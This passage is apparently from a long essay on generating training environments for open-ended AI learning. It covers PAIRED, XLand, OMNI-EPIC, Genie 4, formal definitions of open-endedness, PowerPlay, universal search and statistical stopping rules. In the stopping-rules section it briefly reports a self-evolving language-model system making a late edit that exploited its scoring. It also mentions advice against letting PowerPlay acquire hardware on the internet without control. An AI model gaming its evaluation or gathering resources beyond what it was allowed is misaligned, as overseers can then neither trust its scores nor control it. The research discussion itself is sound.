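An adversary trained only to keep the protagonist's score low could wall in the goal, which teaches the protagonist nothing. An adversary trained to maximise regret gains nothing from that maze, because the antagonist fails there too. It also does better with the single wall than with the corridor. Agents get more reward for reaching the goal quickly, so the antagonist's score, and with it the regret, is highest on the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to walk round a wall, the regret there disappears and the adversary has to build something harder.

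Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three networks reach an equilibrium, in which the adversary and antagonist together could not do better against this protagonist, then the protagonist's strategy minimises the largest possible regret. They also show that such a strategy succeeds in every solvable environment if any success is worth much more than any failure, successes differ little in value, and some strategy succeeds wherever success is possible. This is because, under those conditions, failing in a solvable environment always causes more regret than succeeding inefficiently.

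In practice, nothing guarantees that the networks will reach an equilibrium. The antagonist is also only a stand-in for the best possible player. If a maze is solvable but too hard for both agents, its regret is zero, just as if the goal were walled in, so the adversary gets no reward for building it. PAIRED can therefore stop generating useful environments when its two agents perform equally well, even if both are weak. Its published procedure repeats "while not converged", which gives it a definite endpoint that POET lacks, but convergence doesn't correspond to any particular level of ability.

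Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on human-designed mazes that they had not seen in training. In one called Labyrinth, the PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials. Agents trained against an adversary rewarded only for their failure did so in 10 per cent, and agents trained on randomly placed blocks never did. In a harder maze the figures were 18, 0 and 0 per cent. PAIRED's adversary had built maze-like corridors without being given a definition of a maze.

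PAIRED also did better than the researchers' closest approximation of POET, which used populations of agents and hostile adversaries. That version lacked a filter against impossible environments, a central part of POET, so the comparison does not settle which method is better.

Later researchers extended the idea to games with opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which keeps a population of opponents. For each opponent, it stores environments in which the learner's regret against that opponent was high. MAESTRO searches over opponents and environments together because the opponent that is hardest on average and the environment that is hardest on average do not always make the hardest pair.

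### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

POET and PAIRED worked with small networks in simple worlds. In 2021, DeepMind presented a similar approach on a much larger scale with XLand, a three-dimensional game world. A program combines a landscape, a set of goals and sometimes other players into games such as hide-and-seek or placing one object next to another. As in POET, a filter keeps the tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy for the current agent. An outer loop adjusted the filter's limits during training according to how broadly capable the resulting agents were, so DeepMind did not have to set them all by hand.

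Each XLand agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps, playing about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. It then earned at least some reward in all but a handful of test games it had not seen, and people could not do that handful either. This is a low bar, since an agent can earn some reward without playing well. A more telling result is that the agents could learn hard new games with about 30 minutes of further training, while an untrained agent could not learn those games at all.

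DeepMind's 2023 Adaptive Agent, like RL², learns a new task by storing in memory what happens, without further training of its weights. DeepMind extended XLand with hidden rules about what happens when objects touch, so the agent has to experiment to find out how each world works. The extended version allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. On new tasks, the agent tried things out, worked out the rules and improved over a few minutes, about as quickly as human players.

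DeepMind varied parts of the Adaptive Agent's design and training separately, and found that larger networks, longer memories and a richer pool of tasks all improved its ability to adapt. Choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked better than choosing them at random, and one successful selection method used an estimate of regret. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* lists this automated curriculum among the techniques behind the agent's abilities, along with distillation, in which a new network learns from an already trained one.

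This is good evidence that a wide and well-chosen range of environments can produce fast, general learning within a world. But people designed that world and the rules for combining its parts. The 10⁴⁰ tasks all involve moving around and handling coloured objects, so adding more of them would not teach an agent to read.

### Language models that write environments

Filtering tasks by difficulty can still leave an endless supply of dull ones. *OMNI* (2023), a paper that Clune co-wrote, describes this as a key problem for open-ended learning. An environment can offer infinitely many learnable tasks, and nobody has found a formula for which are interesting. OMNI uses a large language model to judge this, because the model has absorbed many human judgements about what is interesting from its training text. It combines the model's judgements with a measure of how fast the agent is learning. In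 the paper's experiments, this combination worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning speed alone.

OMNI chose among tasks in worlds that people had built. Its successor, which Clune also co-wrote, generates the worlds as well. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes each environment as a computer program, including the code that rewards the agent and checks whether it has succeeded. The process works as follows:

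1. The system looks through its archive of earlier tasks, both solved and failed, and gives the language model a few that are relevant.
2. The model proposes a new task in words, for example crossing a moving bridge, that should be interesting and within reach.
3. The model turns the description into code for a physics simulator.
4. A further query to a model asks whether the result is interestingly different from the most similar tasks in the archive. If not, the system discards it.
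5. An agent trains on the task. If it succeeds, the task joins the archive as a basis for later ones. If it fails, the system can try an easier variant.

Code can describe far more environments than POET's list of obstacle sizes can, in principle any that a computer can simulate. The language model also narrows the search, because it tends to produce things that people would recognise as tasks. This partly solves the problem Clune foresaw with unrestricted encodings.

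However, the longest demonstration did not train any agents. To show how varied the tasks could become, the researchers generated a long series and assumed that every task had been solved. They also ran the complete loop with real training, but for far fewer tasks. Writing an interesting environment took a few queries to a language model, whereas learning to act in it took a full training run. The long demonstration is therefore evidence that the language model can invent varied tasks, but not that agents can learn them as fast as it generates them.

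Using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting also ties the generator to human taste as the model has learned it. This helps keep the tasks relevant to people, as Clune wanted. But the model could miss a stepping stone whose value nobody has noticed, such as the stumps that led a kneeling walker to learn to stand.

### What generated worlds can supply in late 2026

DeepMind's Genie models generate environments without a physics simulator or code. Each is a neural network that produces the next moment of a scene from what has happened so far and what the user does. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds* (Gangwar, 2026) reported the announcement of Genie 4 on 28 October 2026, when only selected testers could use it. Google began opening it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan three weeks later, according to *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026).

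Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* generates a virtual world from a text description or an image. A user can move through the world and change it with further instructions while it runs. According to its web page, the model can simulate colliding objects, flowing water, characters that behave naturally, and sound. DeepMind suggests using these worlds to train agents such as SIMA, its general-purpose agent for virtual worlds. In a robotics experiment, a language model wrote a step-by-step plan for a task, and Genie 4 generated a simulation of the robot from those steps.

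The same page lists limits that matter for training. Genie 4 supports about a minute of continuous interaction. Objects and details can change or drift, especially in longer sessions or when the user moves around. Simulating interactions among several independent agents and depicting real places accurately remain research problems. An agent could practise picking up a cup in such a world, but not running a kitchen for an afternoon. It might also learn habits that depend on the model's mistakes, such as expecting objects to vanish when it looks away.

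Sessions can be somewhat longer. In *Genie 3*, a talk on the previous model, Ball and Spencer describe worlds that stay consistent for minutes and say that agents could train in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". A curriculum also needs goals, though, and people supplied them when Google tested Genie 3 with the SIMA agent. Google said in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* that the model only simulates the results of the agent's actions, without access to its goal.

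Genie supplies scenery and some physics for nearly any situation someone can describe. Another program still has to decide which world the agent should enter next, what it should try to do there, and whether it has succeeded. OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to make these decisions, and it could be combined with Genie. Checking for success would be harder in a generated video than in a simulator, where a program can read the exact position of every object.

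### Is this as hard as building general AI?

A sceptic might say that generating every useful training environment, as the third pillar requires, is as hard as building general AI itself. Suppose that general AI should be able to do physics, run a business and comfort a grieving friend. The generator must produce environments for practising all of these and must tell good attempts from bad ones. A program that can do so would seem to understand physics, business and grief already, in which case anyone who could build it would not need it.

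Generating environments automatically may be feasible because setting a problem can take much less understanding than solving it. PAIRED's adversary, for example, only places blocks on a grid and learns from the difference between two agents' scores. Clune's main example is evolution, which produced a huge range of environments without any understanding, largely because each solution created new environments. Gazelles created a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs created one for the microbes inside them. Clune hypothesizes that researchers can find general principles for generating good environments, and that this will be easier than writing the whole curriculum by hand. A generator also doesn't need to produce every useful environment, only enough to train an agent that learns quickly and could then learn the rest in the real world.

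Evolution proves that a process can generate training environments automatically, but not that anyone has enough computing power to run one. Clune conceded that generating environments, his third pillar, might take orders of magnitude more computing power than was available in 2019. He predicted that good principles would also reduce the amount needed by orders of magnitude, but he had no estimate of whether that would be enough. The principles found so far are to seek moderate difficulty, novelty and high regret. They have worked in worlds that people had already restricted to walking, mazes or coloured objects.

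The other reply is to start from human data. Clune suggested in 2019 that a generator with internet access could make tasks out of real photographs, videos of people and animals, textbook problems and existing benchmarks. OMNI-EPIC and Genie both take this approach, since they depend on models trained on human text or video. The objection is partly right, because much of the understanding that the sceptic says a generator needs now comes from people. But this does not establish the sceptic's conclusion, since the language model in OMNI-EPIC could describe a moving bridge and write a test for crossing it, although it could not control the robot that had to cross.

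How far automatic generation can go probably depends on how easily a program can check success. A few lines of code can confirm that a robot has crossed a bridge, and a proof checker can confirm a proof that the generator could not have found. For such tasks, the generator can be much less capable than the agent it trains. But judging whether somebody has comforted a friend well takes much of the same understanding as doing it. The sceptic's objection still applies to tasks like this, and a generator would need human judges or a model that has learned to judge as they do.

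## What makes a generator open-ended?

The first version of POET eventually slowed down, and all the generators that trained agents trained them in narrow worlds. Whether any of these generators was open-ended depends on the definition, which researchers have not settled. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still found no full consensus on a definition for evolving systems.

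Stanley and colleagues take natural evolution as their model, because it keeps inventing new problems as well as new solutions. Lisa Soros and Stanley had earlier proposed four conditions that an evolving system must meet:

- Individuals have to pass some nontrivial test before they can reproduce.
- New individuals create new ways of passing it.
- Individuals decide for themselves how to interact with the world.
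- Nothing limits how large and complex they can become.

These conditions are meant to be necessary but not sufficient, so a system could meet all four and still stagnate. A later program by Jonathan Brant and Stanley evolved mazes alongside the robots that had to solve them. Stanley and colleagues speculate that after a billion years it might produce mazes the size of the solar system, with robots able to solve them. They are unsure whether that would satisfy the field's most ambitious aims. A bigger maze is new, but an onlooker may learn nothing more from it than from a smaller one.

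### Surprising and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that deals with this problem. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be mazes, agents or scientific papers. An observer studies the first t of them and then predicts a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that prediction, and let E[ ] be the average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

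- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stops studying at any point, the generator will eventually produce an artifact that is harder to predict than everything before it, though the error does not have to rise with each artifact. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. For example, a student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but would predict both better after reading the work that led up to them.

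The observer's way of measuring error determines which features of an artifact count, so the definition has no separate requirement that artifacts be interesting. For example, a student reading physics papers tries to predict the methods and results and ignores the fonts. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix this measure in advance, without knowledge of the system.

### Noise, counting, Go and a frozen language model

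The table applies the definition to four simple cases.

| Artifacts | Observer | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random noise** | Anyone who can learn the odds | No | At first |
| **Ever larger numbers** | Someone who has spotted the rule | No | Nothing left to learn |
| **Ever larger numbers** | Someone who always guesses the last number again | Yes | Yes |
| **Go strategies from self-play** | A professional player | Yes, so far | Yes, so far |
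| **Go strategies from self-play** | A perfect player | No | Nothing left to learn |
| **Go strategies from self-play** | An average player | Yes | Up to a point |
| **Text from a frozen language model** | Someone who can model all its training data | Not for ever | At first |

A television showing random noise never repeats a picture, but once the observer knows the odds of each brightness, every future picture is equally hard to predict. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that keeps switching to an arbitrary new kind of noise. It can keep surprising the observer, but it is not learnable, because the earlier kinds of noise don't help predict the next one.

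A program that counts upward is a harder case. An observer who has spotted the rule predicts every number exactly, but another might always guess that later numbers will equal the last one seen. After 10 numbers, this second observer's guess is off by 30 for the 40th number and by 40 for the 50th. After 20 numbers, the errors fall to 20 and 30. In general, after t numbers the error for the Tth number is T − t, which grows with T and shrinks with t. The counter therefore meets both conditions, so even a trivial program can be open-ended for an observer who misses a simple rule.

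Hughes and colleagues treat the successive versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as the artifacts. Professional players find its moves unlikely yet winning. They improve by studying those moves, but later versions still beat them. No version would surprise a perfect player. An average player is surprised sooner than a professional, but eventually can no longer learn anything from the program's style.

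A Go program of fixed size cannot keep surprising players forever, even professionals, because it can take only a finite number of forms, and one of them must be the hardest to predict. Open-endedness also does not guarantee a thorough search. Researchers have found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat strong self-taught Go programs.

A language model with frozen weights has learned from a fixed body of data. Hughes and colleagues argue that an observer who can model the same data will eventually stop being surprised by the model's output. No person can do that, so people may go on finding the output new for a long time, but they will also start to forget what they have read. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a reader working through ever harder Wikipedia articles. Once the reader has forgotten what a derivative is, an article about the chain rule becomes harder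 to follow, and the sequence of articles is no longer learnable for that reader.

A language model with frozen weights may still be open-ended, because its output also depends on the text it is given. Hughes and colleagues accept that a model could in principle keep recombining ideas in an open-ended way if something outside it checked the results. OMNI-EPIC has this structure. Its archive of tasks grows even if the language model never changes, so a test for open-endedness would have to cover the whole system, not just the model.

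### Whose surprise counts?

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft to show that open-endedness depends on the observer. A student of aerospace engineering could be surprised by the designs and learn from them, but a mouse could not learn from them, and a superintelligent alien would find nothing new in them. Stanley and colleagues similarly argue that bicycle gears are an innovation only if there are hills that people want to climb.

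This makes it hard to call any system open-ended without qualification. Hughes and colleagues reply that the question becomes objective once the observer is fixed, because researchers can then measure how well that observer predicts. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree. They call an observer reasonable if its predictions come to resemble those of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours the shortest.

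Such an observer would not be fooled by a counter, but it might be too good at prediction. In time it would learn to predict, almost without error, any program that receives no outside data and uses no true randomness, however inventive the program looked to people. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, that a system with a fixed design, rule and starting state cannot produce irreducible new information. Neither result rules out a program that surprises people indefinitely, because people cannot compute what it will do next. To judge open-endedness usefully, an observer must be able to spot a simple rule but still be surprised by a complicated one.

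Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers. To test a system, they suggest asking people directly, using language models as judges, or training a separate program to predict the system's artifacts. The last two are cheaper, but a system that is open-ended for a program might not be open-ended for people. A generator can also stop being open-ended for people without changing, if its products become too difficult for them to learn from.

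### Counting new goals

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, set a weaker requirement. They call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something that the observer considers new. Such a process produces infinitely many different things, because there is always another new one to come.

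They apply this to agents that receive a goal along with their observations and learn to act differently for different goals. Such an agent faces an open-ended problem if an open-ended process produces its goals, whether they come from the agent, its environment or a teacher.

Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that their definition admits trivial cases. An agent could set itself the goal of counting to 1, then 2, then 3, for ever. A robot with a top speed of 10 metres per second could aim for 9, then 9.9, then 9.99. They suggest that the observer could insist on substantially new goals, or that the process could be required to invent new kinds of goal as well, such as jumping after running. Neither remedy includes a criterion for what counts as substantially new or as a different kind. The definition also doesn't require the agent to get better at anything.

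Hughes and colleagues define newness as unpredictability and also require learnability, which excludes noise. This makes their account more precise, but applying it requires measuring an observer's prediction errors. The simpler definition only requires someone to judge whether each goal is new.

### Counting what survives

Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds evolving systems in software, tried to measure open-endedness without relying on an observer's surprise. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) attach a counter to each component of an evolving system, such as each distinct genotype. The counter goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. If three genotypes have lasted 5, 3 and 1 steps, the diversity is 3, the total activity is 9 and the mean activity is 3. Another statistic, new activity, covers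 components whose counters have just become high enough to suggest that they are useful.

Some components survive by luck. To allow for this, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the system in which births and deaths happen at the same times but chance decides which individuals they happen to. They then sort systems into three classes:

1. Nothing useful evolves.
2. Useful components keep appearing, but diversity and mean activity stay within limits.
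3. Useful components keep appearing and diversity grows without limit.

They put the fossil record in the third class, using families of organisms as the components. Echo, an artificial ecosystem they considered especially promising, did not reach that class. The same system may fall into one class when researchers count genes and another when they count bodies or behaviours, so the method replaces the observer's surprise with a human judgement about what to count.

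Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* uses a stricter version of the test, which compares each component with the shadow separately. Geb, Channon's own virtual world, is the only self-contained artificial system that has reached the third class on this version. Other researchers tried to trick the stricter test with deliberately unlifelike systems and failed.

Yet Stanley and colleagues say that anyone watching Geb and similar worlds could see that they were nothing like nature. Creatures learned to chase each other, but little else of interest was obvious. Channon concedes that Geb's behaviour soon becomes hard to make out, and advises researchers to look at what has evolved as well as the statistics. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models that eventually met the 1998 criteria for unbounded activity, and concluded from their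 "underwhelming success" that open-endedness must involve more than meeting those criteria.

*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) still recommends the 1998 classification as the best available, but notes that it does not account for whether new traits build on earlier ones. This is a serious gap for an AI generator, which needs later agents to benefit from what earlier ones learned. Learnability comes closer to capturing this, but it concerns what the observer learns rather than what the agents do.

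### PowerPlay, an algorithm without a last step

Most of these definitions describe what an open-ended process produces without saying how to build one. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, wrote down an explicit algorithm that always looks for the simplest problem it cannot yet solve. It starts with some solver, such as a neural network. In each round, a search procedure tries out candidate programs, and each candidate has a limited time to do three things:

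1. **Invent** a new task.
2. **Modify** a copy of the current solver.
3. **Demonstrate** that the current solver fails at the new task, while the modified one can do it and can still do all the earlier tasks.

When a candidate succeeds, PowerPlay stores the task, adopts the modified solver and starts the next round. The pseudocode has no last round and no condition for leaving the loop.

PowerPlay treats the "simplest" problem as the one that takes the least time to find, solve and check. In one version, each candidate program gets a share of the running time that halves with every extra bit of its length, and PowerPlay keeps doubling the total time until a candidate succeeds. Nobody has to rate the tasks for difficulty or interest. A task can also be to do old tasks with less time or memory.

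Schmidhuber argues that limited memory keeps PowerPlay from inventing trivial tasks forever by storing a separate answer for each. Once memory runs out, the solver has to reuse code across tasks, and code that general will usually solve many untried tasks too, so they no longer count as new. He admits that the method is greedy, so a long supply of easy tasks may keep it from reaching hard ones.

In *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) used a small neural network with 1,120 connections to move a viewing window over a photograph of Lugano. To complete a task, the network had to respond to a given input by halting in a particular internal state. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, it learned 67 new sequences of movements and found 273 ways to simplify itself. Each new skill changed only 2.9 connections on average, because small changes disturb fewer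 old skills and are quicker to check. Srivastava and colleagues did not test whether these skills helped with tasks that people set.

PowerPlay is designed to add only tasks that are new to its own solver. If the solver counts as the observer, PowerPlay meets Sigaud and colleagues' definition for as long as it keeps finding such tasks. It is much less clear that a person would learn anything from the sequence. Srivastava and colleagues say that the network's changes may be hard to interpret, and they compare the network to a baby whose inner life its parents cannot see.

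An algorithm that runs forever may still stop inventing new tasks. In the strict version of Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, the solver can never return to an earlier form, because each form failed at a task that all later ones must solve. A solver with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ forms, so with fixed memory PowerPlay must eventually stop finding new tasks, even if it keeps searching. More memory would postpone this, and Schmidhuber allows for programs that acquire more hardware, but he advises against letting a general version do so in an uncontrolled setting such as the internet.

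### What a finite run can show

No finite run can prove that a generator is open-ended. If one generator has surprised its observers for a million steps, another could produce the same million artifacts and then repeat the last one forever, and no record of those steps could distinguish the two. Sigaud and colleagues say that one would have to wait forever for proof. They also quote a 1969 paper that makes the same argument about intelligence: if the range of tasks that people can master is infinite, no one can ever finish proving that a machine matches them.

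A finite run cannot strictly disprove novelty either, because the next surprise may come after the run ends. For example, multicellular organisms had been spreading for about 500 million years before the Cambrian explosion produced almost all the major animal groups. Learnability is easier to disprove. It has to hold for every artifact and every stretch of history, so one case where more history reliably fails to improve the prediction disproves it. Hughes and colleagues consider this requirement rather strict and suggest a weaker version that tolerates occasional failures.

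Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon. They give DeepMind's Adaptive Agent a horizon of about one month, because it kept acquiring surprising abilities for about that long during training before novelty began to level off. They attribute the plateau to the limited variety of its tasks and the size of its network, and DeepMind's experiments with larger networks and richer sets of tasks support this. If researchers know why a system plateaued, they know what to enlarge, and the system is unlikely to start producing novelty again without such changes.

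Sigaud and colleagues propose plotting the number of new goals an agent has found over time and extrapolating the curve. If it flattens towards a fixed number, the agent is not open-ended. If it keeps rising, even as slowly as a logarithm, they would count the agent as open-ended. The two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent finds 10 new goals between hour 100 and hour 200. With logarithmic growth, it finds 10 more by hour 400 and another 10 by hour 800. With a flattening curve, it might find half as many each time the hours double, and never more than 20 in total after hour 100. Each further check takes twice as long as the one before, and someone still has to decide which goals are new.

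A program's code can sometimes show whether it will eventually repeat itself when its output cannot. A counter with unlimited memory provably never repeats a number, while a program with fixed memory and no outside input must eventually repeat itself. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) uses the second fact to build a test that can finish. A row of n cells that are each on or off has 2ⁿ possible states, so if it follows a fixed rule in isolation, it must repeat within 2ⁿ steps. A row counts as open-ended if its rule changes over time, it runs longer without repeating than expected for an isolated row, and it goes through a sequence of states that no isolated row produces. In the paper's simulations, only rules that changed in response to the state of the system kept producing such cases as the systems grew. The limit is 1,024 steps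 for 10 cells but about 10³⁰ for 100, so researchers can run this test only on very small systems.

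## How would a generator know when to stop?

No finite run can show that a generator will keep inventing forever. Showing that a generator has reached a target is easier, because it only requires evidence that the latest product meets a set level. The quality of that evidence depends on the stopping rule and the test it uses.

### Threshold, budget and stall

Let M(t) be the score that the generator's product gets on a test in round t, and let c be the level it has to reach. A threshold-stopping generator halts at

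T = the smallest t for which M(t) ≥ c

The rule uses the measured score because nobody can observe the product's true ability. If no product scores c, the run never ends. The two common alternatives do not use c.

| Rule | The run ends when | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | The measured score first reaches c | A lucky product passes, or c is out of reach |
| **Budget** | The run has used a set number of rounds, hours or dollars | Success was one round away, or progress ended long ago |
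| **Stall** | Recent rounds have brought too little improvement | A pause looks like the end |

Designers can combine these rules, as Lehman and Stanley did when they gave their maze runs both a goal and a limit on trials.

In self-evolving systems, a language model repeatedly edits its own prompts or written skills and keeps the edits that score better. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) reports that such systems usually stop when they reach a set budget, and proposes a rule that stops them when improvement stalls. In every round, the rule compares the proposed version with the current one, question by question, and places a mathematical bet against the claim that proposals still raise accuracy by at least one percentage point on average. The stake grows when proposals do poorly and shrinks when they do well. A new bet starts each round so that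 early gains cannot hide a later stall. The run ends when any bet has grown to 20 times its original stake.

On SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, this rule ended a 40-round run at round 4 and returned to the version from round 1. That version answered 82.43 per cent of unseen questions correctly, compared with 82.00 per cent for the full run. The shorter run also processed 91.6 per cent less text. On another benchmark, the rule stopped the run before a late edit that exploited the scoring and made the system worse.

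Watching the score would be less reliable. A rejected proposal leaves the score unchanged, so a flat stretch is weak evidence about the quality of the proposals, and improvement sometimes resumes afterwards. But Yin and colleagues also assume that once proposals stop being worthwhile, no later ones will be. That is plausible when a system is tuning a prompt for one benchmark, but much less so for a search like POET, where the kneeling walker made no real progress until an agent from another course replaced it. The rule also gives only modest protection against false alarms. If every proposal is still worthwhile, it guarantees only an average run of at least 20 rounds.

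### Universal search

The clearest example of a threshold rule is universal search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin devised in the early 1970s. The short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces it with two programs that both solve a problem, when nobody knows which is faster. Alternating between them and stopping at the first answer takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Universal search does the same with every possible program. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all get equal shares of the time. Instead, a program l bits long gets a share of 2⁻ˡ, which halves with each extra bit.

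A common version works in phases:

1. In phase i, take every program of up to i bits.
2. Run each one for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps, including the time needed to check its output.
3. If the checker confirms a solution, return it and halt.
4. Otherwise, start phase i + 1, in which every program gets twice as long.

If the problem is to factor a large number, the checker only has to multiply the proposed factors together. Suppose a 3-bit program (unrealistically short) could find the factors and have them checked in 100 steps. It gets 64 steps in phase 9, which is too few, and 128 in phase 10, so the search halts by the end of phase 10. The code used to write the programs keeps their shares from adding up to more than 1, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps and all ten phases together take fewer than 2,048.

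Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that, in general, the search takes at most about 2ˡ times as long as the program that solves the problem, including checking. This factor does not depend on the size of the number to be factored, which is why Levin could describe the method as optimal up to a constant factor for any search problem. But the constant is enormous. If the program in the example were 100 bits long, the bound would exceed 10³² steps. PowerPlay uses a version of the same time-sharing scheme.

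Universal search can safely stop when it finds a solution because its checker is exact. In factoring, for example, the checker multiplies the proposed factors and compares the product with the original number, so it doesn't matter how many programs have failed or how strange the successful one is. But if no solution exists, the search runs forever, and no phase shows that there is nothing to find.

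*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) extends the theory from ordinary programs to agents built on language models, but it still assumes an oracle that verifies solutions. Hutter's algorithm doesn't need to check outputs because it searches for proofs that a program solves the problem, but this requires a formal statement of the problem. Hutter writes that his theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems. General AI is poorly specified, so its generator would have to rely on tests that a program could pass partly by luck.

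### What a noisy checker does

Suppose that, to pass the test, a product must convince at least 50 of 100 judges, each in a separate conversation, that it is human. Suppose also that every product so far is too weak, with a true success rate of 40 per cent. The number of judges each product fools then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 4.9, so each has about a 2.7 per cent chance of passing.

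This would be a reasonable error rate for testing one product, but a generator tests many. Among 100 independent candidates, the chance that at least one passes by luck is

1 − (1 − 0.027)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 94 per cent

After 25 candidates, the chance that at least one has passed when it should have failed is already about 50 per cent. A generator that stops at the first pass will therefore probably stop with a product that should have failed.

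*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) describes the same problem in a version of universal search for tasks with random results. Phase i tests up to about 2ⁱ programs, so the opportunities for a bad program to pass by luck roughly double with each phase. Wrongly rejecting a good program matters less, because the next phase tests it again. The paper suggests requiring stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows, and running extra trials before the search halts.

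In the imitation example, the generator could treat the 100 conversations as a screening test. Any product that passed would then have to fool at least 200 of 400 new judges. A product with a true rate of 40 per cent has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of passing this retest, and the chance that any of 100 such products passes both tests is less than 1 in 10,000. On average, fewer than three of the 100 products would need the retest, which would add only about 1,100 conversations to the 10,000 already held. A good product, which fools 60 per cent of judges, would still pass both tests about 98 per cent of the time.

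The retest must not include the screening results, because the product was selected for its luck in those conversations. It should also use new judges, because if the generator has been building on the products that scored best, later products may have adapted to the original judges' habits.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how large this effect can be. They let small language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 others when the fixed set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a retest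 needs a large set of fresh questions.

No fixed pair of tests is strict enough for an unlimited search. About one in a million of the 40 per cent products would pass both the screening test and the retest, so a generator that tried a million of them would be more likely than not to halt falsely. One solution is to limit the chance of a false halt over the whole run and divide that allowance among the candidates. For example, the kth candidate's tests could be allowed an error of 5 per cent divided by k(k + 1). The first candidate would get 2.5 per cent and the second about 0.8, and the total would never exceed 5 per cent, however many candidates there were. Later candidates would need more judges, but the number would grow slowly, because the chance of a lucky pass falls roughly exponentially with the number of judges.

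*SGM* (2025) uses such a budget to limit the chance that a self-modifying system ever accepts a change that is not an improvement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) deals with the harder case in which the system keeps using the same benchmark. Each decision to accept or reject a candidate reveals something about the benchmark and can influence later candidates, so the paper divides its budget among all possible histories of decisions. Each history's share shrinks quickly as the benchmark is reused, because twenty decisions already have about a million possible histories.

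Testers also need to set the length of each test in advance or use a method designed for repeated checking. If they instead check the running total after each judge and declare a pass as soon as at least half have been fooled, a product with a true rate of 40 per cent will pass 80 per cent of the time, provided the test can go on indefinitely. The product has a 40 per cent chance of fooling the first judge and passing immediately. In the other 60 per cent of cases, there is a two-thirds chance that its successes will eventually equal its failures, which adds another 40 percentage points. This is a version of the seventeenth-century gambler's ruin problem. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2026) traces the study of sequential stopping rules to that problem.

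Even a sound procedure can need many trials to judge a product close to the threshold. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* estimates the number as z²σ²/m², where σ² is the variance of a single result, m is the distance between the product's true rate and the threshold, and z is about 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With a threshold of 50 per cent, a product at 40 per cent needs 92 conversations, one at 49 per cent needs 9,600, and no number is enough for one at exactly 50 per cent. Stopping with a product at 49 per cent may do little harm, so a designer could accept that error. Setting the threshold above the best achievable score is worse, because the search may then never end. The paper proves that its search ends if the threshold is slightly below that score.

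### Reaching the answer without knowing it

Even with perfect, noise-free evidence, a learner that is guaranteed to reach the right answer eventually may have no way to tell when it has reached it.

Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, give a simple example in which a learner fills in a table. All computer programs are numbered, and the table has a row for each of the first n programs, for some chosen n, and a column for each of n possible inputs. An entry should be 1 if the program eventually halts on that input and 0 if it runs forever. The learner starts with all zeros. It runs every program on every input for a limited number of steps, changes the entry to 1 wherever a program has halted, and repeats this with a higher limit, without end.

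Every program that halts does so after finitely many steps, and the table has only n² entries, so eventually every entry is correct and the table stops changing. But a learner that sees a 0 cannot tell whether the program will never halt or just needs more time. A general method for detecting when the table is complete would solve Turing's halting problem, which no program can do.

Edmonds and Gershenson conclude that learning is fundamentally different from computation. That seems too strong, since an ordinary computer can run their learner, and they admit that the difference depends on requiring a computation to halt. Their example still shows that proving a learner will converge doesn't provide a rule for when to stop it. PAIRED, for instance, is supposed to run until it converges, but detecting convergence would require a further test.

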